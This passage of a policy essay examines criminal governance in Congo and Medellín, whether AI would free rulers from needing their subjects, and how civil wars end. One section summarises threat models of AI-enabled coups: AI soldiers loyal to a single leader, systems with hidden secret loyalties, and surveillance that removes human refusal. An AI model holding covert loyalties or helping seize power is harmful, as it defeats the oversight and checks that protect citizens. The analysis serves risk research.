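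A group that has settled can also go back to robbery. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues studied a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing certain villages. The rebels then plundered the people they had taxed. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues concluded that armed groups hold back from arbitrary theft only while they expect to keep collecting taxes for a long time. Olson made the same point about rulers who expect a short reign.

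The rebels did not turn to plunder where the government negotiated with them, but the talks damaged the government's legitimacy. A government trying to recover lost territory may have to choose between risking plunder and losing legitimacy, unless it can arrive with enough people to protect the villages immediately.

### The gangs of Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a professional bureaucracy, plenty of tax revenue and about as many police officers per resident as Los Angeles. It also has more than 350 small gangs, called *combos*, and almost every poor or middle-income neighbourhood has one. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison, and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019.

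A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members and controls a few blocks. It makes most of its money selling drugs. Many combos also stop fights, collect debts, punish thieves and settle quarrels between neighbours, sometimes by fining both sides. In return, some residents and businesses pay a weekly fee called a *vacuna* (vaccine). Among those who pay, the median is about $1 for a household and $2 for a business.

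In the survey, residents rated how often the state and the combo each responded to 17 common problems, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The state averaged 0.41 and the combos about 0.34, but in 31 per cent of neighbourhoods residents rated the combo more responsive. The combos had their largest lead when someone refused to pay a big debt. They were also easier to reach, because many city offices close at night, on Colombia's frequent holidays, and for part of December and January.

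Residents had mixed feelings about the combos. Only 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Among businesses, 27 per cent thought the vacuna was too high, compared with 54 per cent for city taxes. But about half of respondents said that anyone who refused to pay would face threats or assault. Some combos openly favour whoever hires them or knows them best, and residents have few ways to complain.

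Combo leaders told the researchers that they governed more to keep the police away from their drug corners than to collect fees. If a street is quiet, nobody calls the police, and senior officers have no reason to send units that the combo can't bribe or intimidate. Leaders also believed that grateful neighbours would hide them and warn them of raids.

If they were right, more policing could give a combo more reason to govern. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change in the city's internal borders. In 1987, Medellín increased its districts from 6 to 16, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. This left some blocks with a more distant headquarters than their neighbours across the new border. Over the next three decades, the city more than doubled its police officers per resident and raised its own security spending about twentyfold, so blocks near a headquarters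 were closer to the added police and spending.

The researchers compared pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of the new borders. In blocks 400 metres closer to the state, reported state governance was about 11 per cent higher, though this could be chance, and reported combo governance was about 23 per cent higher. The effect on combos was strongest in the most promising locations for drug sales and almost absent in the least promising ones. This fits what the leaders said about protecting their profits.

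The combos seem to have been wrong to expect gratitude from residents. In areas with good drug markets, blocks closer to the state had more gang rule, but residents there thought less of both the combo and the state. Keeping order may still have helped the combos by giving the police less reason to come.

Nobody recorded where gangs were before 1987, so the researchers had to assume that gang locations did not influence how the city drew its borders. They checked whether economic growth near the headquarters could have attracted gangs instead, and found too little growth to explain the result. The estimates for the state and the combos are also too imprecise to show that combos responded more than the state did.

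### When the city tried to do more

Medellín's government also ran an experiment, described in *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers helped it choose 80 small areas with 1,000 to 3,000 residents each. For 20 months from early 2018, the government helped residents in 40 of these areas organise, sent officials to deal with local problems and connected people with agencies that settle disputes. It did not add police. The researchers estimate that the 40 areas received at least ten times as much attention as before.

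On average, residents hardly noticed, and their views of the state and of local security barely changed. An earlier version of *Gang rule* reported no decrease in gang rule.

The average combined very different results from different areas. Where the state was already relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by about 10 per cent, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40 per cent. Where combos had been stronger, residents saw no improvement, and their opinion of the state may have got slightly worse. The researchers had expected the reverse, because areas with a weaker state had more to gain.

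City officials seem to have kept fewer of their promises in the weaker areas. The officials reported little interference from combos, whose members worried about the police and did not see municipal staff as a threat. They may have lacked the local contacts they needed, or residents may have been less able to complain when officials didn't turn up. The researchers warn of "neglect traps", in which politicians who need quick results put their effort where the state already works. They also caution that the evidence comes from differences within a single experiment of modest size.

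The two studies looked at different kinds of state presence. The border change put some blocks closer to both police and civilian offices for three decades, while the experiment added only civilian services for less than two years. A combo has a reason to govern more if police threaten its drug sales, but a visit from a municipal official gives it little reason to respond. Neither study supports the idea that gangs leave when the state increases its presence.

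### How many people live with criminal rule

*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extensive estimate for the region, based on a 2020 survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Respondents said whether criminal groups operated where they lived and, if so, what those groups did. About 14 per cent said that the groups kept order or reduced crime, with national figures from 5 to 26 per cent. That corresponds to between 77 and 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million when the answers are reweighted to match census data.

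These people live with criminal governance but may not have to obey it. Someone might live near a gang that bans robbery around its drug corner and never have any dealings with it. The question also referred to a person's "municipality or neighborhood", so some respondents may have been thinking of their whole city.

The researchers think the survey is more likely to undercount criminal governance than to overcount it. Interviewers struggled to enter some gang-controlled areas in El Salvador, and respondents in several countries apparently thought they could choose only one activity. A 2023 survey in Colombia that asked only about people's own neighbourhoods found that 15 per cent lived with criminal governance, compared with 9 per cent in the 2020 data. In the 2023 survey, 14 per cent said they had to obey a criminal group's rules.

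Most of these people also live under a state. According to an article in LASA Forum, residents of gang-run areas can vote, attend state schools and pay utility bills. The police can usually enter when they want, though they rarely stay long.

Uribe and colleagues found that gang rule is more common where the state has a larger presence, which is evidence against the idea that gangs govern only where the state is absent. Compared with criminal groups that operate without governing, those that govern tended to be in districts with more police stations, military bases, schools and other public institutions per person. Residents who reported criminal governance also had more confidence in the government and were less likely to call the police corrupt.

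This correlation has several possible explanations. A busy port might attract both the state and gangs that want to tax it. Prohibition can also help gangs to govern, since it raises the price of drugs and gives them more money to spend on armed men. Mass imprisonment has strengthened prison gangs, some of which now control streets outside. The researchers favour the explanation that pressure from the state leads gangs to govern, as in Medellín, but they cannot establish this from their survey.

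### Conditions for criminal rule

Armed groups took over protection where there was something valuable to guard or tax, such as lemons, minerals or a drug corner, and where men with experience of violence were available. In Sicily these men had served feudal lords, in Congo they came from militias and the army, and some of Medellín's combos began as neighbourhood defence forces against left-wing militias. People also lacked a court they could use. The state might be far away, or they might be dealing drugs, in which case they couldn't sue over a stolen shipment even with a court nearby.

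A power vacuum can therefore exist in one activity even where the state is otherwise strong. Medellín's government collects taxes and builds roads in neighbourhoods where the combo handles unpaid debts. More police may do little to fill this gap, since people will still need a way to collect debts. A small-claims service that opens in the evening might do more, as long as the city runs it in the neighbourhoods that most need it.

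These conditions help explain where criminals sell protection, but not how they treat people. Combos have a reason to keep order because disorder brings police and scares away customers. Blattman and colleagues contrast them with gangs in El Salvador, which extorted money and provided little or no order. El Salvador has almost no retail drug trade, so its gangs may have had less to lose from disorder.

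If a government destroys a gang's drug business, it could remove the gang's main reason to keep the peace, and a crackdown that shortens the gang's expected future could make it more predatory, as in Congo. If the government leaves the gang alone, residents go on living under rulers they can't remove. Muggah, in *Criminal Governance, Politics of Control in Latin America and the Caribbean*, warns of the risks of harsh crackdowns, which politicians in the region increasingly favour. It would be safer to set up working courts and protection for residents before attacking the gang's income, though Medellín's experiment shows how hard it is to set these up.

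### Whether AI creates these conditions

The Medellín survey dates from 2019 and the Latin American one from 2020, so neither can show whether recent AI has changed criminal rule. Both help to distinguish criminal rule from ordinary crime.

AI makes some crimes cheaper. It can write a convincing message in a language the fraudster doesn't speak, and the British tests described earlier suggest that it can make hacking attempts cheap. But a gang that robs ten thousand strangers in forty countries does not govern them, because it doesn't settle their disputes or stop anyone else from robbing them. To show that criminals were using AI to govern people, researchers would need to find a group that used it to charge the same people regularly, keep other criminals away and punish those who broke its rules. Evidence that AI has increased fraud or extortion would not be enough, however strong it was.

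A purely online gang would find it difficult to provide protection. A combo can keep rivals out of a few blocks because its members live there and know who belongs. A gang that has broken into a company's network can promise not to attack again, but it usually can't stop a gang in another country from attacking. Its protection is worth little unless it can also defend the company's systems, and a company that wants them defended can usually hire a lawful security firm.

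AI could also weaken the mechanism that let the Sicilian mafia raise its prices. Thieves could not rob every farm at once, so when they found one guarded they moved to the next, which put unguarded farms at greater risk. An automated attack might reach every company at once, so defending one would not make the others any less safe. But if attackers still had to choose their targets, because each attack needed scarce computing power or human attention, companies that could not afford good defences would be attacked more often as others improved theirs.

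The danger seems greater from groups that already control territory. The NDC-R needed a census and a staff of tax collectors to get money from people whose incomes it couldn't see. With access to phone payments and cameras, an AI system might do much of that work, which would let a small group tax more people or tax them more heavily. The same tools would help a government tax and protect people, so much would depend on who used them first. Hammond predicts that neighbourhoods will buy their own drones and cameras as the state declines, and the Sicilian example suggests that the owners might use them for more than stopping burglars.

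AI still can't do everything a combo does. For now, young men who live nearby usually have to stop a street fight or throw a violent husband out of the neighbourhood. The combo also relies on residents to warn it when the police are coming. If cameras and software did this instead, the combo would have one less reason to care what residents thought.

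## Whether rulers still need the people they rule

A Medellín gang has some reason to keep its neighbours content, because they can hide its members or warn them of a police raid. Governments have needed much more from the people they rule: workers whose output they can tax, soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. All of these people can refuse, run away or do the job badly. Some writers on AI think this need has protected ordinary people at least as well as elections have. If machines could do these jobs instead, a transition might favour oppressive states.

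### What a ruler loses when people refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways states have depended on their people. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also needed most people to pay their taxes more or less willingly, since it could not force everyone all the time. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police with humans, who may ignore an order or stand aside when a crowd attacks the palace.

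Machines might make a ruler like Olson's stationary bandit, who gains by letting his subjects produce, depend on them much less. At the tax rate that brought him the most, he collected 25 and left his subjects 25. If he gets machines that bring him another 1,000 a year without his subjects' help, his subjects will provide only about 2.4 per cent of his income instead of all of it. He would then lose very little if they all stopped working.

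He might still provide for them, since a road that was worth building before is still worth building. But he has much more to lose if they overthrow him. Suppose a school brings him an extra 2 a year in tax, after costs, but also makes his subjects better at organising and raises his chance of losing power each year by one percentage point. When his income was 25, that risk cost him an average of only 0.25 a year, so the school was worth having. With 1,025 at stake, it costs him about 10 a year, so he is better off closing the school.

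The example assumes that nobody has to run the machines. If running them took fifty engineers, those engineers could cut off 1,000 units of income by stopping work, so the ruler would treat them very well. Everyone else would depend on the engineers taking their side.

### The vote and the threat of revolt

In the nineteenth century, the rich in much of Europe let poorer people vote, although they had good reason to expect the new voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. They could have offered money instead, but they would have had no reason to keep paying once a protest died down. The vote solved this commitment problem because voters could demand the money in quiet years too.

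For example, suppose a revolt would give the poor 6 a year for good. The rich can afford to pay them 10 in any year when a revolt is possible, and will pay nothing in other years. If the poor are organised enough to revolt only one year in ten, they can expect an average of about 1 a year, so they should revolt while they can unless the rich give them the vote. If they could revolt eight years in ten, they could expect about 8 a year and would have no need to. (The numbers are illustrative, and assume that people care about later years almost as much as the present one.)

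This helps explain why Germany did not become a democracy in the nineteenth century, although it had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that German workers could believe promises of future benefits because they were a constant threat to their rulers. The rulers gave them a welfare state and kept power.

The best evidence for the theory comes from Britain. The Luddite riots began in 1811 and the Swing riots in 1830. The next year, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform of 1832 increased the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. After riots in Hyde Park in 1866, a second reform raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban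 constituency. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a growing belief in equality among the rich doesn't explain why Sweden and Germany became democracies so much later than Britain and France. Educated people all over Europe were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century. They do accept that changing values mattered most for women's suffrage, which had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor.

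Another possibility is that politicians extended the vote to gain supporters. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the reform of 1867, then lost the next election. The reform increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the countryside, where the party's support was concentrated. This would have been a strange way to win votes, although a party can misjudge what voters will do.

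A handful of European countries can't prove the theory, and Acemoglu and Robinson say the American evidence is more mixed. They also posted a correction to the paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), so it is safer to check the paper's formal results against that version. The vote is harder to withdraw than a cash payment, but the model assumes it can't be withdrawn at all. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote from 2.8 million men a year later.

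If the theory is right, technology that made revolt hopeless would be especially bad for people who could not yet vote. In the model, the rich pay nothing and share no power when they face no threat of revolt. Existing voters would fare better, as long as the government still had to respect election results.

### Mass armies

Soldiers had another kind of leverage over their rulers, because a government that armed a tenth of its people had to worry about what they wanted. Armies of that size became practical only with railways. Earlier armies had to find much of their food on the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved.

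In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared the army sizes of thirteen great powers across 443 country-years of war between 1600 and 2000. They dated the railway era from 1859, when France moved troops by rail to fight in Italy. After that date, armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles became a practical weapon, the share was about 2 points lower. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, seems to have made little difference. The version published in 2014 repeats this conclusion.

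The evidence about railways is stronger than the evidence about missiles. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments that expected war usually took over existing railways rather than building more track. The missile evidence is weaker because few wars involved great powers after 1970, and because countries that acquired cruise missiles were also developing other long-range weapons, including nuclear ones.

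The study measures the size of armies but not soldiers' rights. Democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform, which could be because voters were more willing to serve or because governments rewarded service with votes. The dates only partly support the second explanation. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 but did not introduce conscription until 1916. Russia made conscription universal in 1874 and stayed an autocracy for decades. Germany and Sweden did become full democracies at the end of the First World War, but Sweden had not fought in it.

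Britain, France and the United States kept their elections when they no longer needed such large armies, which is somewhat reassuring. But they still needed the same people to work and pay taxes. Advanced AI could remove all these needs within a short period, which no earlier technology did.

### Needed but badly paid

People can be indispensable as a group and still gain little from being needed. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019). Allen calls this period the "Engels' pause", because Friedrich Engels described the condition of English workers towards the end of it. Allen's later study, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), finds that the average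 real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while wages became more unequal.

In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen argues that owners saved and invested part of their growing profits, which drove economic growth. The profit rate doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and from the middle of the century real wages grew in line with productivity. Factory owners had needed workers all along, but they could easily replace any one worker, and most workers could neither vote nor wait long for a better offer.

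Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the idea that owners gained at workers' expense. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers don't spend their wages only on what they make. Suppose a weaver produces a third more cloth but the price of cloth falls by a quarter. Her cloth sells for the same total as before, so her employer can pay her the same wage and keep the same profit, but if the price of bread hasn't changed, she can't buy any more of it.

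In the working-paper version, Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". If he is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for the fear that machines will let owners take everything. But on either account, people who were essential to the new economy waited two generations for their living standards to rise much. Their wages began to keep up with productivity before the reform of 1867, so the vote can't have been the only reason they eventually gained.

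### Oil without taxpayers

The closest existing case of a ruler with income from machines is probably a government that relies on oil revenue. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a *rentier state*. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway. A government that can sell oil has less reason to educate people in order to tax them later.

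Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s, when they were desperately poor. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money. Infant mortality there fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

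Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers treat their people differently depending on what they believe they must do to stay in power. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had an obvious reason to win people over. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the rich share when they feel threatened. If so, oil alone doesn't determine how a ruler treats people, and a ruler who relied on machines might also be generous if he feared his subjects.

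The link between oil and autocracy is hard to establish because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. Some were already autocracies when they found oil, and foreign governments may have protected their rulers to secure supplies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, put its oil money into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each resident.

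Oil states still need people to drill the wells, guard the pipelines and staff the ministries, even if many of these people are foreigners. If AI and robots could do all that work too, a ruler would depend on his people even less than the ruler of an oil state does.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it. Labour now receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Companies therefore have to attract workers and make things people want. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, a company that kept human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would shrink, and so would people's ability to influence companies through what they buy.

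A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would lose part of its reason to keep workers healthy and educated. It might also use AI to draft laws, decide cases and run the police, because human officials are slower and more expensive. Elections could continue, but citizens and politicians might struggle to understand what the government was doing. Companies could use their new wealth to lobby against rules that would slow automation, and blocking those rules would make them richer still.

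In a milder version of this future, people live comfortably on benefits or investments but have little say in where society is going. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford what they need to live. The paper says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

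Drago and Laine reach similar conclusions by comparing AI to oil. They define the *intelligence curse* as what happens when powerful organisations gain general AI and lose their incentive to invest in people. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, nobody would have an economic reason to pay for the schools. To tell whether the curse has begun, they suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 per cent among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it rose towards oil's share of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, governments would be coming to depend on AI companies instead of on people.

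The share of tax revenue that comes from companies rather than workers is a useful test of whether governments still need their citizens, because statisticians already collect the figures. But governments might lose interest in them before or after tax revenue changes. A high corporate share would also show that governments still depended on the people who ran the AI companies, who would gain the leverage that workers had lost.

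Both arguments depend on how much governments treat people well because they are useful. Retired people produce little, seldom fight and cost governments a great deal, but democracies give them pensions and health care. They do so because retired people can vote, younger people expect to be old one day, and many voters care about their parents. These reasons would remain even if paid work disappeared. The example is only partly reassuring, since today's pensioners live among workers who pay for their support and would protest if the government let pensioners starve.

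### Coups and obedient machines

A ruler who doesn't need people's money may still need their obedience. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a theory of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers usually don't want to fight their own army, so most will side with whoever they think will win. A soldier may dislike the government but obey it because he expects everyone else to. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable. A minority can succeed this way even if most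 of the army prefers the old government, because soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think.

A coup that succeeds at first can still fail if the rest of society won't cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread. Elected leaders who remove checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela, also need cooperation, so they must keep giving their supporters reasons to go along with each step.

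The Forethought report names three ways in which advanced AI could make a seizure of power easier:

| Risk factor | What it means | What it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI workers or soldiers openly obey one leader | The need to persuade officials and soldiers |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly serve someone else | The ability of inspectors to see whom a system obeys |
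| Exclusive access | A few people control AI that is far better at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design | Opponents' ability to keep up |

A leader might achieve the first without planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival quickly buys robots to replace soldiers. The robots' designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so nobody knows what the robots will do until the two conflict.

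Obedient machines would change Singh's game, because a leader would not have to persuade them that he was winning. Machines that stopped working in a constitutional crisis might be little better, since a small force could then win unopposed. But under the same theory, machines could also make a coup harder. Soldiers can't be sure what other soldiers intend, but inspectors from several parties could test a military AI and publish the rule it follows. If everyone knew that most of the army's machines would resist an illegal seizure of power, a false radio announcement would achieve little. This would require reliable tests for secret loyalties, which would probably be difficult, according to the report.

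Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He supposed that a coup would need two uncertain steps, such as a leader deciding to do something egregious and the technology working, each with a 40 per cent chance. Those figures give 16 per cent rather than 10, and he wondered whether the total should be higher still because either a company or a president could try. He gave no date by which a coup might happen. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough to use for much else.

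He also gives reasons to doubt that a company could do it. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated equipment, and its contractors would check designs for obvious flaws. Company leaders might fear that an AI they had trained to deceive others would also deceive them. According to the April 2025 report, all three risk factors required AI much more capable than the systems of the time. Early in 2026, when the Pentagon asked for Claude without restrictions, Anthropic still argued that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

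### Watching people who might protest

A revolt also depends on what people expect others to do. Suppose a thousand people want to protest, but 900 of them will join only if they see at least 100 others in the square. If the police use cameras to identify ten of the first hundred and detain them before they reach the square, only 90 turn up and the other 900 stay at home. The government has prevented a protest of a thousand by arresting ten people, and it may never learn how many others would have come.

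Some evidence from China suggests that surveillance helps governments control people and also strengthens the companies that supply it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI since the early 2010s. After local unrest, governments bought more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. Companies that won contracts went on to develop more new products, including some for commercial customers.

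The study covers an earlier generation of AI, in a country that already had a powerful police force. The same cameras might achieve much less where courts release people the police detain without good reason. The study also can't show whether people became more satisfied or just more afraid.

Newer AI could let governments run surveillance with fewer people. Cameras already record far more than officers can watch, and phone networks carry more conversations than they can listen to. If software can pick out the few recordings and calls that matter, a government needs fewer analysts, so fewer people are in a position to refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Nobody has measured how close any state has come to this.

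The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how the power to refuse could move from officials to suppliers. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude from being used for mass surveillance of Americans. Human analysts with the same objection could have resigned or complained to a court or a newspaper, and thousands might have done so separately. When software does their work, the government has to overcome only one company's objection, or switch to a company that doesn't object.

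### What might protect people who are no longer needed

People may stay useful for a long time. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, trade unions, high costs and cautious managers could all slow automation, and they expect robots to lag behind software. As long as machines need people to repair them, build their chips or run their power stations, those people can strike. But their leverage protects others only if there are many of them or if they care about everyone else. In the example with 1,000 units of machine income, a ruler could pay each of fifty engineers 2 a year, four times what all his subjects together used to keep, and keep 900 himself.

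Designers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought's report recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. A machine could refuse more dependably than a soldier, because it wouldn't obey out of fear for its family. However, whoever controls a machine's training can change how it behaves, a kind of control no one has over a soldier's conscience. The machine's refusals would protect people best if several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could change them.

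Rulers might also be generous because it would cost them little. With an income of 1,025, the ruler could double what his subjects have to live on by giving them another 25, or 2.4 per cent of his income. When he collected only 25, the same gift would have taken everything he had. This supports Herd's hope that a secure owner of advanced AI would share its benefits. But the rulers of Equatorial Guinea could have afforded to give far more than they did, and people who depend on one ruler's mood for gifts have little protection.

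Drago and Laine worry that a government that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind a competitor that didn't. How far it fell behind would depend on how much it gave. Suppose an economy grows by 30 per cent a year if its government reinvests everything, and proportionally more slowly if it gives some of its income away.

| Share of income given to people | Growth per year | Lead of a state that gives nothing, after ten years |
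|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29.3% | about 6% |
| 10% | 27% | about 26% |
| 20% | 24% | about 60% |

A state could therefore give away a small share of a very large income without much danger. Keeping people's share of the economy near its present level would be harder, especially if attack took fewer resources than defence and a small lead was enough to win a war. Competition might allow people to live comfortably but put a state at a disadvantage if it kept them as important to the economy as they are now.

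Votes and property could give people a claim that doesn't depend on their work. Norway's residents gain from oil whether or not they work in the industry, but their government owns the fund, so they control it only through elections. If citizens instead owned shares in the machines directly, a ruler who wanted the money would have to confiscate it openly from millions of people. He might still try, because subjects who owned half the machines in the example would receive 500 a year, a much more tempting target than the 25 they used to keep. The safety of their shares would therefore depend on the courts.

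The website of The Intelligence Curse argues that institutions alone won't be stable, and that developers should also build technology that keeps people economically useful. For example, AI could make a nurse more productive instead of replacing her. That would preserve some of the protection people get from being needed, and give them more time to strengthen the courts and elections they might later have to rely on. It would work only as long as a nurse with AI did the job better or more cheaply than AI alone, unless the law required a human nurse or patients insisted on one.

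Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and people who already live in democracies when advanced AI arrives may have a similar advantage. Davidson thinks the rulers of already fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, are much better placed to use AI to remove the remaining limits on their power. Many people there can't vote a government out or rely on a court to protect their property from it, so being needed at work or in the army may be most of the protection they have.

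## What makes a settlement last

Votes and courts can protect people whom a ruler no longer needs, but only if he has a reason to respect election results and court rulings. Supporters of an early balance of power think people can secure such protections before a new technology makes anyone too strong. Others expect those who become strong to ignore rules made beforehand, and think only rules that emerge from a contest for power will last. Civil wars are the best evidence to start with because there have been many and they have ended in different ways.

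### How civil wars end

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiation, compared with only 20 per cent of civil wars. In most of the other civil wars, one side killed, expelled or forced the surrender of its opponents. Walter explains this as a form of the commitment problem. Two countries that make peace can both keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war usually have to end up with a single army. A rebel leader might send home 10,000 fighters in return for half the seats in the cabinet. If the president then dismisses the rebel ministers, their leader no longer has an army to resist with.

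An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. In Walter's data on 41 civil wars, talks always succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the treaty, whatever the fighters' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when no outsider did. But only about eight of those wars (20 per cent) ended in a settlement, so the finding rests on few cases.

After the peace agreement of December 1979, a British governor took charge of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and about 1,500 Commonwealth troops monitored the ceasefire. Some 20,000 guerrillas gathered at assembly points with their weapons. The troops could not have defeated them, but their presence meant that Britain and its partners would witness an attack on either side. The agreement also reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters for at least seven years. The war ended and an elected government took over, but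 the guarantee covered only the handover of power. A few years later, after the monitors had left, the government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where the main rival party had most of its support.

In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), Walter counted a settlement as successful if the fighters had drafted it together, the opposition could still bargain as a group, and the war stopped for at least five years. This definition is narrow, because a country could meet all three conditions and still treat most of its people badly.

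Her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), argues that fighters need guarantees of outside protection while they disarm and of a share of power in the first government after the war. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied power-sharing in 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They looked at four ways former enemies can share power: dividing political offices, giving regions some self-government, combining their armies, and agreeing on how to distribute land and money. The more of these an agreement included, the longer peace tended to last. A side that loses an election may still have officers in the army or control of a province, so it has less to fear from losing.

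### Whether victory lasts longer

A total victory removes the need for guarantees, because the loser no longer has an army to start another war. Licklider (1995) found that fighting resumed after about half of negotiated settlements but only about 15 per cent of military victories. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, examined civil wars from 1940 to 2002 and also found that peace lasted longer after victories, especially when rebels won. Toft argues that victorious rebels have an army strong enough to keep the peace and a motive to do so, because they need public support to govern.

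Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took the capital in 1986. They built a much stronger state than their predecessors had. But the Lord's Resistance Army fought a separate rebellion in the north for about two decades, and Museveni was still president forty years after his victory.

These rates are difficult to compare because wars that are easy to end for good tend to end differently from wars that are hard to end. Suppose that, of 100 civil wars, 50 are easy and have a 20 per cent chance of starting again, and 50 are hard and have a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that how a war ends doesn't affect these chances, but that most of the easy wars end in victory.

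| How the war ends | Easy wars | Hard wars | Expected to restart | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 40 | 10 | 13 | 26% |
| Negotiation | 10 | 40 | 22 | 44% |

Victory looks much safer in this example, even though it does nothing to keep the peace. The same problem affects the evidence on guarantees, since outsiders might offer to protect only agreements that would have held anyway. Research suggests that peacekeepers, however, go to the harder cases. *Mediated War and Civil War*, which reviews this literature, reports that peacekeeping after a war is still associated with longer peace, but says only that power-sharing "may" lengthen it. Rebels tend to win against governments that were already weak or unpopular, which could explain part of Toft's result.

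Licklider's study also found that military victories were more likely than negotiated settlements to be followed by genocide, a finding that matters more to civilians than the rates do. A defeated side that is unable to fight again is also unable to protect its people.

### Autocracies born of revolution

Some of the most durable governments of the past century began with extreme violence. Regimes such as those of the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran survived famines, wars and economic failures that would have brought down most dictatorships. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) attributes their survival to the conflict that revolutionary governments provoke with powerful enemies at home and abroad when they try to remake society. Many such governments fall quickly, as the Hungarian Soviet Republic did in 1919 after 133 days. Those that survive emerge with leaders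 who trust one another, an army and police that the ruling party built itself, and no church, landowning class or rival party strong enough to organise opposition.

A settlement can last without protecting the people who live under it, as the rule of the Chinese Communist Party shows. The famine that followed the party's Great Leap Forward killed at least 15 million people between 1959 and 1961, and by many estimates far more. The party stayed in power. Its soldiers and officials remained loyal, and the starving peasants had no organisation left through which to resist.

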